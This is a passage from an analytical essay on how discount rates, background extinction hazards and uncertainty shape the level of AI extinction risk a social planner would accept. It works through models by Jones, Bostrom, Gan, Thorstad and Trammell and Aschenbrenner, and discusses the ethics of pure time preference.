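The Markus' Academy summary of Jones's lecture at Princeton calls this kind of choice "lives vs lives" rather than lives against consumption. The upper limit on welfare limits the value of extra wealth but not of extra years of life. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, quotes Jones as calling it surprising that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more.

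Houlden describes a version of the model that shows where the 25% comes from. It has two discount rates, one that people apply to their own later years and one that the planner applies to later generations. Suppose people discount their own lives at 1%, and AI halves a death rate of 1%. A life is then worth 50 years of steady welfare without AI and 66.7 years with it, so longer lives alone justify a risk of up to 25%. The planner's rate cancels because every generation gains in the same proportion. An overlap in the planner's rate therefore doesn't change the cutoff, but an overlap of 0.1 percentage points in the personal rate would lower it from the correct 26.3% to 25%.

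The value a planner places on longer lives also depends on the birth rate. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. If the birth rate fell by half a percentage point along with mortality, R would stay at 2% and the cutoff would return to 7.1%.

Jones argues that his result does not depend on permanently faster population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population eventually doubles and then stays constant. A planner who doesn't discount would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% for that doubling. This answers the objection about endless growth, but the gain still comes from having twice as many people alive at once. If the world could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the same planner would see no gain in total welfare.

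In the blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) considers it more natural to assume that AI would change births too, and has it raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is then 52% if the planner counts every additional person fully, 36% if welfare depends on the logarithm of the population, and 8% if additional people add even less to welfare. The 36% is unreliable because it depends on setting the initial population to 1, whose logarithm is zero. But the range from 52% to 8% shows that the value placed on additional people can affect the acceptable risk far more than a 0.1-point change in the discount rate.

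Jones's planner also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, a view that could lead to lower cutoffs.

### When AI lowers other extinction risks

AI might also protect humanity from other dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Bostrom expects the danger without it to grow as other powerful technologies emerge. Such an AI would lower the background hazard, so the hazard would no longer be the same with and without it.

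Suppose consumption is constant, impatience is i, and successful AI permanently lowers the background hazard from b to b_AI. V is then u ÷ (i + b) without AI and u ÷ (i + b_AI) with it, which gives

q* = (b − b_AI) ÷ (i + b)

If AI would halve an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, a planner with no impatience would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 50% to launch it. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average without AI and 2,000 years if it survived the launch, so a 50% chance of survival leaves the expected total unchanged. With impatience of 1% a year, the planner would accept a risk of only about 4.5% for the same protection, because the later centuries it makes possible count for much less.

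If the modeller includes b in ρ and treats ρ as fixed, the calculation omits the protection. The planner then discounts both worlds at i + b and accepts no risk in return for the protection. The next table adds a case in which the modeller handles b correctly but leaves a duplicate AI hazard of 0.1% in the discount rate.

| Impatience | Cutoff, each hazard counted once | Cutoff, AI hazard of 0.1% duplicated | Cutoff, background hazard fixed inside ρ |
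|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0% |

Double counting makes the planner too cautious here, as it did with mortality. Fixing the background hazard inside ρ counts the hazard only once but rules out any effect of AI on it. For a patient planner, this is the more serious mistake.

Protection can easily outweigh wealth in such a planner's decision. A planner with no impatience, a γ of 2, a background hazard of 0.1% and a constant population would accept a risk of up to 0.7% for a singularity alone. If the singularity also halved the hazard, the planner would accept up to 50.3%, nearly all of it for the protection. If AI instead raised the background hazard, the protection formula would give a negative cutoff, so the planner would refuse even a launch that carried no risk of its own, unless AI brought other benefits.

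The 50% figure holds only if the hazard would otherwise stay at 0.1% forever. If humanity would have halved it anyway after 100 years, AI only brings the improvement forward, and a planner without impatience should accept a risk of no more than 4.8%. Anyone who justifies a large gamble by pointing to other dangers therefore has to argue that those dangers would last for many centuries without AI.

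Bostrom's own calculation has the same structure but concerns the deaths of people who are already alive. If their remaining life expectancy is 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, launching it lengthens their expected lives as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. More generally, if m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and w is how many times better a year of life becomes, the cutoff is

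1 − m₁ ÷ (w × m₀)

Bostrom then adds a discount rate and explains that it should exclude the chance of dying before later benefits arrive, because the model already contains mortality. This is the rule against double counting, applied to individual deaths. With a pure time preference of 3% and no change in the quality of life, the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If one of those three percentage points reflected the chance of dying, the correct rate would be 2% and the acceptable risk would be 54%.

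### When the planner can wait

In the cases above, the planner either launches AI now or never does. Someone who can wait for a safer system faces a different calculation, and the effect of the overlap again depends on what AI offers. Let s be the chance that humanity survives the launch, and let w again be how many times better a year of life is afterwards. Waiting another year postpones the better future and exposes people to the background hazard, but they also get a year of ordinary life and a better s. The wait is worthwhile if the yearly proportional increase in s is greater than

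(i + b) − (i + b_AI) ÷ (s × w)

A duplicate k in the discount rate adds k × (1 − 1 ÷ (s × w)) to this threshold. If s × w is below 1, the threshold falls and the planner waits too long. If s × w is above 1, the threshold rises and the planner launches too soon.

For example, suppose the discount rate for impatience is 1% a year, the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, AI would halve that risk, and the chance of surviving AI's launch is 98%. If life after the launch is no better than before, the chance of survival has to grow by 0.029% a year to justify waiting. Counting the background risk twice adds 0.1 percentage points to the discount rate, which lowers this threshold to 0.027%. If life becomes twice as good, the double counting instead raises the threshold, from 0.56% to 0.61%.

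Two models can disagree about whether impatience favours delay if they differ on whether AI makes life better or only longer. Bostrom finds that discounting always favours a later launch if AI makes life longer but no better. A planner who discounts heavily cares less about the extra centuries and more about surviving the next few years. If AI makes life much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, since waiting postpones the improvement.

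In Houlden's extension, the benefit comes as faster growth, so a delay loses some of it from the start. A six-month pause that makes AI 5% or 10% less dangerous lowers welfare in most of the cases tried. It raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the danger by the full 10%. In such a model, a duplicate hazard in ρ would count against a pause that might be worthwhile at the correct rate.

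### When the planner can pay for safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the risk society accepts is the hazard that remains after it has paid for safety. Their ρ excludes man-made dangers, but the model can still show what would happen if someone used a ρ that included them.

The simulated hazard is K × A × x², with A for technology, x for the share of output consumed and K for a constant. With curvature of 1.5, consuming slightly more raises welfare by A × (Ax)^(−1.5) per unit of x. It also raises the hazard by 2KAx per unit of x, and each unit of hazard costs V. Once spending has begun, the planner sets the gain equal to the cost:

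A × (Ax)^(−1.5) = 2KAx × V

Solving this for x and putting the result into the formula for the hazard gives

chosen hazard ∝ A^(−0.2) × V^(−0.8)

If V is 10% higher, the planner spends enough on safety to lower the hazard by about 7%. The response is less than proportional because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. If β is the power of x in the hazard formula, the exponent on V is −β ÷ (β + γ − 1). When β is 2, this exponent is −0.67 if γ is 2 and −0.5 if γ is 3, so higher curvature (γ) makes the hazard less sensitive to errors in V.

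In the long run, the hazard falls towards zero and welfare approaches its upper limit. V then approaches 1 ÷ (ρ(γ − 1)), which is 2 ÷ ρ in the simulation, so the chosen hazard is proportional to ρ^0.8. Raising ρ from 2.0% to 2.1% makes the hazard about 4% higher than it should be. Raising ρ from 0.1% to 0.2% makes it about 74% higher.

Technology in the simulation grows by 2% a year, which eventually lowers the hazard by 0.4% a year. An error that raises the hazard by 4% therefore leaves society facing the risk it should have faced about 10 years earlier, and an error of 74% leaves it facing the risk from almost 140 years earlier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a permanently higher level of technology affects safety policy in much the same way as a proportionally lower ρ, so in their model, counting the hazard twice, which raises ρ, makes a society behave as though it were poorer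 than it is.

The 74% applies only once the remaining hazard is small compared with ρ. While the hazard is still substantial, it makes up much of the total discount rate, so an error in ρ matters less. If the hazard is 0.1% a year and is treated as constant when calculating V, doubling ρ from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the total rate from 0.2% to 0.3%. This reduces V by a third instead of a half, and the planner would choose a hazard about 38% too high.

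## A short period of AI risk and a permanent discount rate

Putting AI risk into ρ causes a second problem, even if the modeller counts the risk only once. A constant discount rate applies in every future year, but much of the danger from AI may come in the few years when people first build very powerful systems.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction in the next ten years, spread evenly, and is safe after that. As before, the hazard during the decade is 1.05% a year. Leaving other dangers aside, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the decade and the same chance of surviving the century. A modeller who permanently adds 1.05% to ρ in effect assumes a new 10% risk in every decade. The chance of surviving a century then falls to 35%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years to about 1 in 38,000.

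The effect on V depends on R₀, the discount rate for everything except AI, which is impatience plus the background hazard. If the AI hazard a lasts for T years, then

V = u × [(1 − exp(−(R₀ + a)T)) ÷ (R₀ + a) + exp(−(R₀ + a)T) ÷ R₀]

The first term is expected welfare during the dangerous years, and the second is expected welfare afterwards. The table gives illustrative values.

| R₀ | V with no AI risk | V with a 10% risk in the first decade only | V with 1.05% a year forever |
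|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000u | 900u | 87u |
| 1% | 100u | 90.5u | 48.7u |
| 2% | 50u | 45.5u | 32.7u |

AI risk that ends after a decade reduces V by about a tenth in every row, while the permanent rate reduces it by 35% in the last row and 91% in the first. The permanent rate also distorts comparisons between projects. In the first row, making AI safe is worth 100u if the risk lasts a decade, but 913u if it lasts forever. A one-time cut in some other extinction risk looks about a tenth as valuable as it is, because the future it protects seems to be worth 87u instead of 900u.

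Double counting lowers V far more if the copy of the hazard in ρ is permanent. With R₀ at 1%, counting the hazard twice during the dangerous decade lowers V from 90.5u to 81.9u. If the explicit term ends after ten years but the copy in ρ continues forever, V falls to 44.3u. A modeller who borrows a rate therefore needs to know which hazards it includes and how long they will last.

### Risk per month and risk per advance

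Gan's distinction between state hazard (from using a system) and step hazard (from training a stronger one) shows why AI risk need not be constant. Before any allowance for safety research, the cumulative hazard H over a period of development is

H = ∫ h(F) × (months spent per unit of capability) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here F is capability, h(F) is the state hazard per month, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Calendar time appears only in the first integral.

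In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. A hazard of 1.20 sustained for a month would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe.) These figures imply a 29% chance of losing control of AI in roughly the first 15 months and, if that doesn't happen, a 65% chance in the last three.

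Averaged over the 18 months, the hazard is 0.92 a year. If that rate were permanent, the world would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe for a decade. In the scenario, the chance is 25%, because the danger ends when development is complete. Gan also runs the scenario with total risks of 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%.

A yearly rate taken from one development schedule is wrong for another. In this scenario, state and step hazard are equal at every date when development runs at full speed. If development took twice as long and nobody used the extra time to make AI safer, the cumulative state hazard would double and the cumulative step hazard would stay the same, raising the total risk from 75% to 87.5%. If all the danger came from steps, the total risk would stay at 75%, but the average yearly hazard would halve.

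The timing of the added months also matters. Waiting a year at the start adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, less than a single day adds at the final rate. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the total risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer later gets through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after month 12.8 would raise the risk.

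Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the extreme case of step hazard as "Russian roulette", in which each experiment carries a fixed risk regardless of how many others are under way. Running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, though never running them would remove it. With state hazard, by contrast, a society that stays forever at a level of technology with any positive hazard will eventually suffer a catastrophe.

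### Whether the danger will pass

The ten-year example assumes that the danger ends. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) calls the broader idea the Time of Perils view, after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan. In 1994, Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets learning how to destroy themselves, with some setting limits soon enough to survive and others perishing. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during the "hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely in the next few centuries. Ord defends a similar view at length in *The Precipice*.

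Parfit hoped that people would settle other planets, where they would be safe from an asteroid striking Earth. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, replies that settlement mainly protects against natural disasters. Ord himself puts the risk from these at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, out of a total risk of 1 in 6. Sagan and Ord also hope that wisdom will catch up with technology. Thorstad finds this too vague to support the enormous fall in risk that the time of perils view requires. A world government, for example, would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with 5% of the world's people.

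Thorstad thinks the best argument for a short period of risk is economic: richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. He objected that an early paper by Aschenbrenner attributes the danger to consumption, whereas technology drives the risks from AI and engineered disease. Technology does raise the hazard in a later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who think the model withstands his criticism. But it still assumes a planner who chooses the best policy for everyone, whereas real governments can leave one another to pay for safety.

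There are also reasons to expect the danger to last. If new technology made this century dangerous, later technology could make later centuries dangerous too. Old threats can remain while new ones arrive, and dangerous methods tend to become cheaper and easier to use.

AI could end the time of perils or prolong it. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends it by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism* takes that possibility seriously and adds that superintelligence may be dangerous only during the transition to it. Superintelligence might also be impossible, in which case people would never face that danger. But building one safe system does not guarantee that every later system will be safe, and Growiec and Prettner allow for an AI whose goals go wrong decades after it takes over.

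The disagreement makes a huge difference to V. Thorstad models the time of perils as a 20% risk per century for a fixed number of centuries, followed by a lower constant risk. The table shows how many centuries' worth of value the future holds under his formula, with no discounting for impatience.

| Length of the perilous period | Chance of surviving it | Value if later risk is 1% a century | Value if later risk is 0.01% a century |
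|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 65 | 6,401 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 14 | 1,077 |
| 50 centuries | 1 in 70,000 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Forever | 0% | 4 | 4 |

The future is worth thousands of centuries only if the time of perils is short and the risk after it is very low. The date the time of perils begins can matter much less. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that, with a hazard based on superforecasters' estimates, the value of scientific research is essentially the same whether the time of perils begins next year or in 15 years.

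Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if the cumulative hazard over all future years is finite. For example, a hazard of 0.2% a year that halves every century adds up to 0.29, which leaves a 75% chance of never going extinct. If the hazard instead falls to 0.001% a year and stays there, extinction is eventually certain, though humanity survives another 100,000 years on average. If humanity has any chance of lasting forever, a steady level of welfare has no finite V for a planner without impatience. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern's theorem requires a finite expected number of future people, and that condition then fails too.

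### When nobody knows the hazard

A planner who can't settle this debate has to allow for several possible hazards at once. Suppose the yearly hazard is constant but unknown, with an even chance of being 0.1%, Stern's figure, or 0.001%. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is

½ × exp(−0.001 × 10,000) + ½ × exp(−0.00001 × 10,000) = 45%

If the hazard were certain to be 0.1%, the chance would be less than 0.01%. Averaging the two hazards first, to get 0.0505%, would give 0.6%, which is also far too low. The planner has to average the survival probabilities, and the discount rate that this implies falls over time:

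| Years from now | Chance that humanity survives until then | Chance that the hazard is 0.1%, given survival | Implied yearly rate at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.0505% |
| 100 | 95% | 48% | 0.0481% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 27% | 0.0278% |
| 5,000 | 48% | 0.7% | 0.0017% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 0.005% | 0.0010% |

The true hazard is constant in this example, but survival is evidence of what it is. At 0.1% a year, humanity would probably be extinct within 5,000 years, so anyone alive after that could be more than 99% sure that the true hazard was the lower one.

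*Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) makes the same argument about uncertain interest rates. If each possible rate is constant, the effective rate is an average that gives more weight to the low rates as the time horizon grows. It falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the possible rates and approaches the lowest of them.

Economists disputed what Weitzman should have averaged. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging the future value of an investment, instead of the present value of its returns, makes the rate rise towards its highest possible level. Gollier and Weitzman reconciled the two methods in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They adjusted the probabilities for how much an extra unit of consumption is worth in each case, which makes the rate decline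 under both methods. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, reports that economists widely agree on something like this conclusion but still differ over the reasons and the exact conditions. The choice is simpler for extinction because the discount factor is a probability of survival, so the overall factor is the average of the survival probabilities under each possible hazard rate.

The biologist Peter Sozou reached a similar result in 1998 for rewards that may disappear before anyone collects them. If the possible values of the annual hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with an average of k, the discount factor after t years is 1 ÷ (1 + kt), the "hyperbolic" curve in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*. With an average hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 9% chance of lasting 10,000 years, and the implied discount rate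 would halve to 0.05% after 1,000 years.

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin explain why Sozou's rate falls. A choice between two future rewards matters only if both last until the earlier date, and the longer they have lasted, the lower the hazard is likely to be. They add that this can't explain why people become less patient as a date approaches, as when they plan in February to do their taxes on 1 April and then put them off. They attribute such reversals to uncertainty about when a reward will arrive, which gives no reason to discount for extinction.

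Greaves warns that a declining rate can lead planners to reverse their own decisions. A rate that declines because of uncertainty about a constant hazard need not have that effect. The weight of year 2,000 relative to year 1,000 is S(2,000) ÷ S(1,000). This ratio will be the same in year 500 as it is today if people have learned only that humanity is still alive. They would reverse earlier plans if they restarted the schedule at 0.0505% instead of lowering their estimate of the hazard to reflect 500 years of survival.

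Ord would discount only at a catastrophe rate. He argues in *The Precipice* that growing wealth is no reason to discount humanity's survival, since survival isn't a sum of money that matters less to richer people. He thinks efforts to reduce risk could lower the catastrophe rate over time. Because the rate is also uncertain, he concludes that we should discount the distant future as if we lived in the safest world we find plausible. That is correct for the yearly rate in the distant future, but the total weight must also reflect the chance that we live in that world. In the example, welfare in year 10,000 therefore gets a weight of 45%, half of what it would get if the lower hazard were certain.

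The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about whether AI risk will end. With R₀ at 0.1%, V was 900u if the 1.05% hazard ended after a decade and 87u if it lasted forever. A planner who thinks the two outcomes equally likely should put V at 494u.

Impatience makes this uncertainty matter much less. In the example with hazards of 0.1% and 0.001%, a planner without impatience should put V at 50,500u, but using the average hazard would give 1,980u. With impatience of 1% a year, the two methods give 95.4u and 95.2u.

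## What justifies discounting once extinction risk is removed

The Stern Review argues that the main ethical reason to discount future welfare is that humanity might not survive to experience it. In a model that gives AI its own hazard term, this argument justifies discounting only for extinction risks other than AI, so the discount rate on welfare should equal the hazard rate from those other risks. A modeller who wants a higher rate needs a moral argument for valuing welfare less simply because it comes later.

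### How small the background hazard may be

The natural part of the background hazard is tiny. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how high it could be, given how long humans have already survived. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. If the yearly extinction risk had been 1 in 870,000, the genus would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, and a higher risk would have made its survival even less likely. The true rate is therefore probably lower than 1 in 870,000.

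This calculation might be biased because only survivors can make it. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested for this by assuming that a species needs time to develop science. In their simplest model, the correction less than doubles the ceiling. Seth Baum raises a separate concern, reported in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), that early humans' survival may be a poor guide to ours because they did not depend on the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

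Suppose that this natural hazard is the whole of R, with no impatience and a constant population. For a singularity with γ at 2, v at 6 and growth of 2%, the cutoff formula gives

q* = 1/7 × 0.00000115 ÷ (0.00000115 + 0.02) = 0.0000082

The planner would accept an extinction risk of up to about 8 in a million, compared with 7.1% at an R of 2%. The singularity only saves people the wait for ordinary growth, and during that wait they would lose the equivalent of about seven years of welfare at the upper limit. Extinction would destroy 870,000 years of welfare at that level. When R is this small, the highest risk the planner would accept is always about seven times the yearly hazard.

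Man-made dangers other than AI raise the figure, but nobody knows by how much. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median superforecaster in the institute's 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.074% from nuclear war, 0.01% from engineered pathogens, 0.0018% from natural pathogens and 0.0043% from other natural causes. These add up to 0.09%. The median for all causes was 1%, and subtracting 0.38 points for AI leaves 0.62%. The two totals may differ because medians need not add up and because the forecasters allowed for dangers they were not asked about. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that technologies not yet invented may well be the greatest direct risk.

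The table turns these estimates into constant hazards and illustrative cutoffs for the same singularity. It assumes that AI leaves the background hazard unchanged.

| What the background hazard includes | Yearly rate | V, in years of steady welfare | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only, at the ceiling | 0.0001% | 870,000 | 0.0008% |
| Superforecasters' separate non-AI risks | 0.0012% | 87,000 | 0.008% |
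| Superforecasters' total, minus AI | 0.008% | 12,500 | 0.06% |
| Ord's total, minus AI | 0.077% | 1,300 | 0.5% |
| Stern's 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.7% |

The cutoffs differ by a factor of more than 800. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century, over 300 times the superforecasters' figure for 2100. More debate may not narrow the range of cutoffs. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months in the tournament without either side changing the other's mind much.

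### Impartiality between generations

The case against impatience is that equal amounts of welfare deserve equal weight unless they differ in a morally relevant way, and a difference in date is not morally relevant. Curing a headache in 2126 therefore does as much good as curing an equally bad headache in 2026. Sidgwick, Ramsey and Parfit all reasoned this way.

Greaves adds two arguments for people who do not find the premise about dates obvious. One comes from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, and that living in the next would make her slightly better off and affect nobody else. An impatient planner may still prefer that she live in this century.

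The other argument concerns the past. If impatience of 1% a year applied backwards as well as forwards, a death in 1926 would have been 2.7 times as bad as one in 2026, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, planners can foresee that they will regret their choices. In 2026, such a planner would refuse to give up two units of welfare in 2050 for three in 2100. In 2100, when neither date is in the future, the same planner would wish they had accepted. Greaves considers this kind of regret less serious than making a plan that one knows one will abandon.

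Pure time preference can be defended without claiming that later welfare is worth less in itself. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek compare a society to a parent, who has reasons to care more about their own child without thinking that the child matters more than a stranger's. They also point out that Ramsey may have opposed discounting less strictly than his famous remark suggests. In a more personal piece, he wrote that the eventual death of the world was so distant that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

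### Special obligations to the living and to kin

The comparison with parents suggests a positive argument for impatience. We may give extra weight to people we have special ties to, and these ties weaken from one generation to the next, so we may give less weight to later generations. The economist Kenneth Arrow defended a version of this view. He accepted impartiality as an ideal but denied that morality requires it.

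Parfit and Cowen, among others, replied that we can value future welfare equally without having a duty to maximise total value. On their view, V should stay impartial, and a separate principle should permit people to favour those close to them. A defender of Arrow can answer that the discounted total was meant only to identify the most advisable policy, not to measure value. The dispute is then about whether a constant yearly discount sensibly represents such favouritism.

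The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whose work Beard and Kaczmarek discuss, recognizes that personal ties explain why people care about their own grandchildren, but not why they should care more about strangers of that generation than about later strangers. He answers that the next generation are the children of everyone now living, taken together. He concedes that this account bases concern on distance in the family tree rather than distance in time.

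A constant rate also discounts the future much more than special ties can justify. At 0.5% a year, welfare 2,000 years from now counts for 1/22,000 as much as welfare today. We may favour our families over strangers in another country, but few people think a stranger's welfare matters that little. After enough generations everyone is equally a stranger to us, so the weight we give to welfare should stop falling.

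Suppose that special obligations make welfare in the next 100 years count ten times as much as later welfare. If the discount rate includes only the natural extinction hazard, the cutoff for a singularity then rises from 8 in a million to 72 in a million. Impatience of 1% a year would raise it to 4.8%. Special obligations can therefore justify accepting somewhat more risk, but not the cutoffs that come from discounting at 1% or more forever.

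Beard and Kaczmarek also argue for discounting on grounds of equality, since later people will probably be better off than we are. Parfit objected that some later people will be poor, and that it would be wrong to discount their welfare just because their contemporaries are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries should be the ones to help them.

In an AI model, the equality argument can also lead to double counting, because γ already reduces the value of extra consumption for richer people. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid this by treating γ as a fact about how consumption affects welfare and putting the moral concern for equality into ρ. A modeller who has already raised γ out of concern for equality can't use the same concern to raise ρ. Since AI would change how fast people grow richer, the part of ρ that reflects concern for equality would also have to differ between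 the worlds with and without AI.

### Arrow's objection about saving

Arrow also argued that a planner without impatience would demand too much saving. The simplest growth model shows why. If capital earns a fixed return r and people save a share s of their income, the economy grows at s × r. The Ramsey rule says that the best growth rate is (r − ρ) ÷ γ. Setting the two equal gives

s = (r − ρ) ÷ (γr)

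If the rate of pure time preference, ρ, is zero, the optimal savings rate, s, is 1 ÷ γ whatever the return on investment, where γ is the elasticity of marginal utility. With γ at 1.5, people would have to save two thirds of their income. Greaves reports that Arrow derived a figure above two thirds from plausible-looking assumptions. She finds the objection that this demands too much saving stronger than the usual complaint that morality asks the rich to give too much to the poor, because here the beneficiaries are richer than those who sacrifice.

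A background hazard of 0.1% lowers the saving rate only from 67% to 65% at a return of 5%. But economists can avoid such a high rate without adding impatience. Partha Dasgupta and others prefer a higher γ, and at a γ of 3 the saving rate falls to a third. Economists can also assume faster technical progress, which makes later generations richer without our saving for them.

Planners who save about the same share of income can accept very different extinction risks from AI. At a 5% return, a planner will save about a third of income if the curvature of utility (γ) is 1.5 and the rate of pure time preference (ρ) is 2.5%, or if γ is 3 and ρ is 0.1%. The first planner, who is more impatient, would accept an 18% chance of extinction in exchange for a singularity, while the second would accept only 0.19%. We therefore can't use intuitions about saving to show that a planner should be impatient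 enough to accept the larger risk.

A similar objection applies to AI. A planner who refuses a singularity because of a 1 in 100,000 risk is asking living people to give up enormous wealth to protect people who will be rich anyway. Someone who finds this too demanding has a reason to limit what the living must sacrifice, but not yet a reason to think that extinction would destroy less of value.

### Respect for people's actual preferences

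Another argument, from democracy, is that governments should discount future welfare because their citizens do and governments should act on their citizens' preferences. Mintz-Woo calls economists "descriptivists" if they take ρ from people's stated or revealed preferences, and "prescriptivists" if they also use moral reasons.

An argument that justifies discounting by people's preferences needs evidence of how much they care about future generations, rather than how impatient they are about their own later welfare. A man who spends his wages instead of saving for a pension may still think that his government should care as much about people born in 2100 as about him. Those people would be harmed by the discounting and cannot vote on it.

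Discount rates inferred from behaviour also reflect both impatience and people's fear of their own death, as Growiec and Prettner showed. A government that wants to respect citizens' views on AI could ask them how much extinction risk they would accept for a given benefit. Their answers would be hard to interpret, but they would at least concern the decision at hand.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

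Experts disagree on the size of ρ. In a 2014 survey reported in *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals, and 180 of them recommended a pure rate of time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. Answers ranged up to 8%, and 38% of respondents chose a figure between 0 and 0.1%.

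Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers. Of the 46 experts they identified, 29 replied and 14 gave a value for ρ, with a median of 0.075%. The difference from the economists is statistically significant, but the sample is very small, and many philosophers declined to give numbers because they were uncomfortable with the framework. Mintz-Woo doubts that knowledge of moral theory helps anyone choose a particular value.

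Modellers should not treat any of these figures as pure impatience. The economists' questionnaire asked for a single rate without mentioning extinction. One economist commented that the rate should include about 0.2% for catastrophic risk, and one philosopher thought it reasonable to include existential risk. Others, such as a philosopher who rejected pure time discounting, had only impatience in mind. If the median of 0.5% included 0.2% for catastrophe, impatience would account for the other 0.3%.

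The two groups agree on climate policy because their differences cancel out. Philosophers discount less for time but more for growing wealth, with a median γ of 1.25 compared with 1 for economists. In the climate model that Nesje and colleagues used, the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 is $219 with the philosophers' medians and $227 with the economists'.

The economists' and philosophers' agreement does not extend to extinction. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and v is 6, the economists' medians imply a risk cutoff of 62%, while the philosophers' imply 4%. Most of the gap comes from γ, because welfare has no upper limit when γ is 1. Keeping the economists' ρ but raising γ to 1.25 lowers their cutoff to 14%, and switching to the philosophers' ρ as well lowers it to 4%. A modeller can't justify a discount rate for an AI model by its sensible results for climate change.

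### When future welfare becomes infinite

Economists also have a technical reason to want a positive ρ. Without one, V may be infinite, or there may be no best plan.

V is infinite if welfare stays positive forever and R is zero. It can also be infinite when R is positive, if welfare grows fast enough. With γ at 1 or above, any constant R above zero keeps V finite in the models discussed here. With γ below 1, welfare eventually grows at about (1 − γ)g, so if γ is 0.5 and growth is 2%, R must be above 1% to keep V finite. When two plans both have infinite V, comparing their totals cannot show which is better.

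There may be no best plan, even when nothing is wrong with any individual plan. Beard and Kaczmarek imagine someone who doesn't care when they consume and whose savings always grow. Waiting another year always leaves more to consume, so this person never starts and lives in poverty despite their growing savings.

Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond proved in the 1960s that treating all dates impartially conflicts with other attractive conditions for ranking endless futures. Greaves collects the replies. Christian Gollier observes that planners can recognise an improvement without knowing the best plan. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed that an impartial and complete ranking is possible if we drop a continuity condition used in the proofs. Dasgupta makes the most practical point, that any positive ρ, however small, solves the problem.

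Dasgupta's reply does not help much with extinction, because the answer then depends on how small ρ is, and choosing ρ only to keep V finite gives no basis for deciding how much risk to take. Halving a very small ρ doubles the loss from extinction and, in the singularity example, halves the risk a planner should accept.

One replacement is to assume that humanity always faces some unavoidable risk, so R can never reach zero. This is a factual claim and needs evidence. The natural extinction record does not supply it, because 1 in 870,000 is an upper bound and the true hazard may be much lower. A final date for humanity would also keep V finite. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the brightening sun will make Earth uninhabitable within several billion years, though people may have left by then.

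Another replacement for discounting is to assume that welfare has an upper limit and add up how far each plan falls short of it, as Ramsey did with Bliss. This works for saving because every reasonable plan approaches the limit, but extinction leaves welfare short of it forever. If there is no other hazard, even a tiny chance of extinction makes the expected shortfall infinite, so the planner should refuse to take any such risk to gain wealth.

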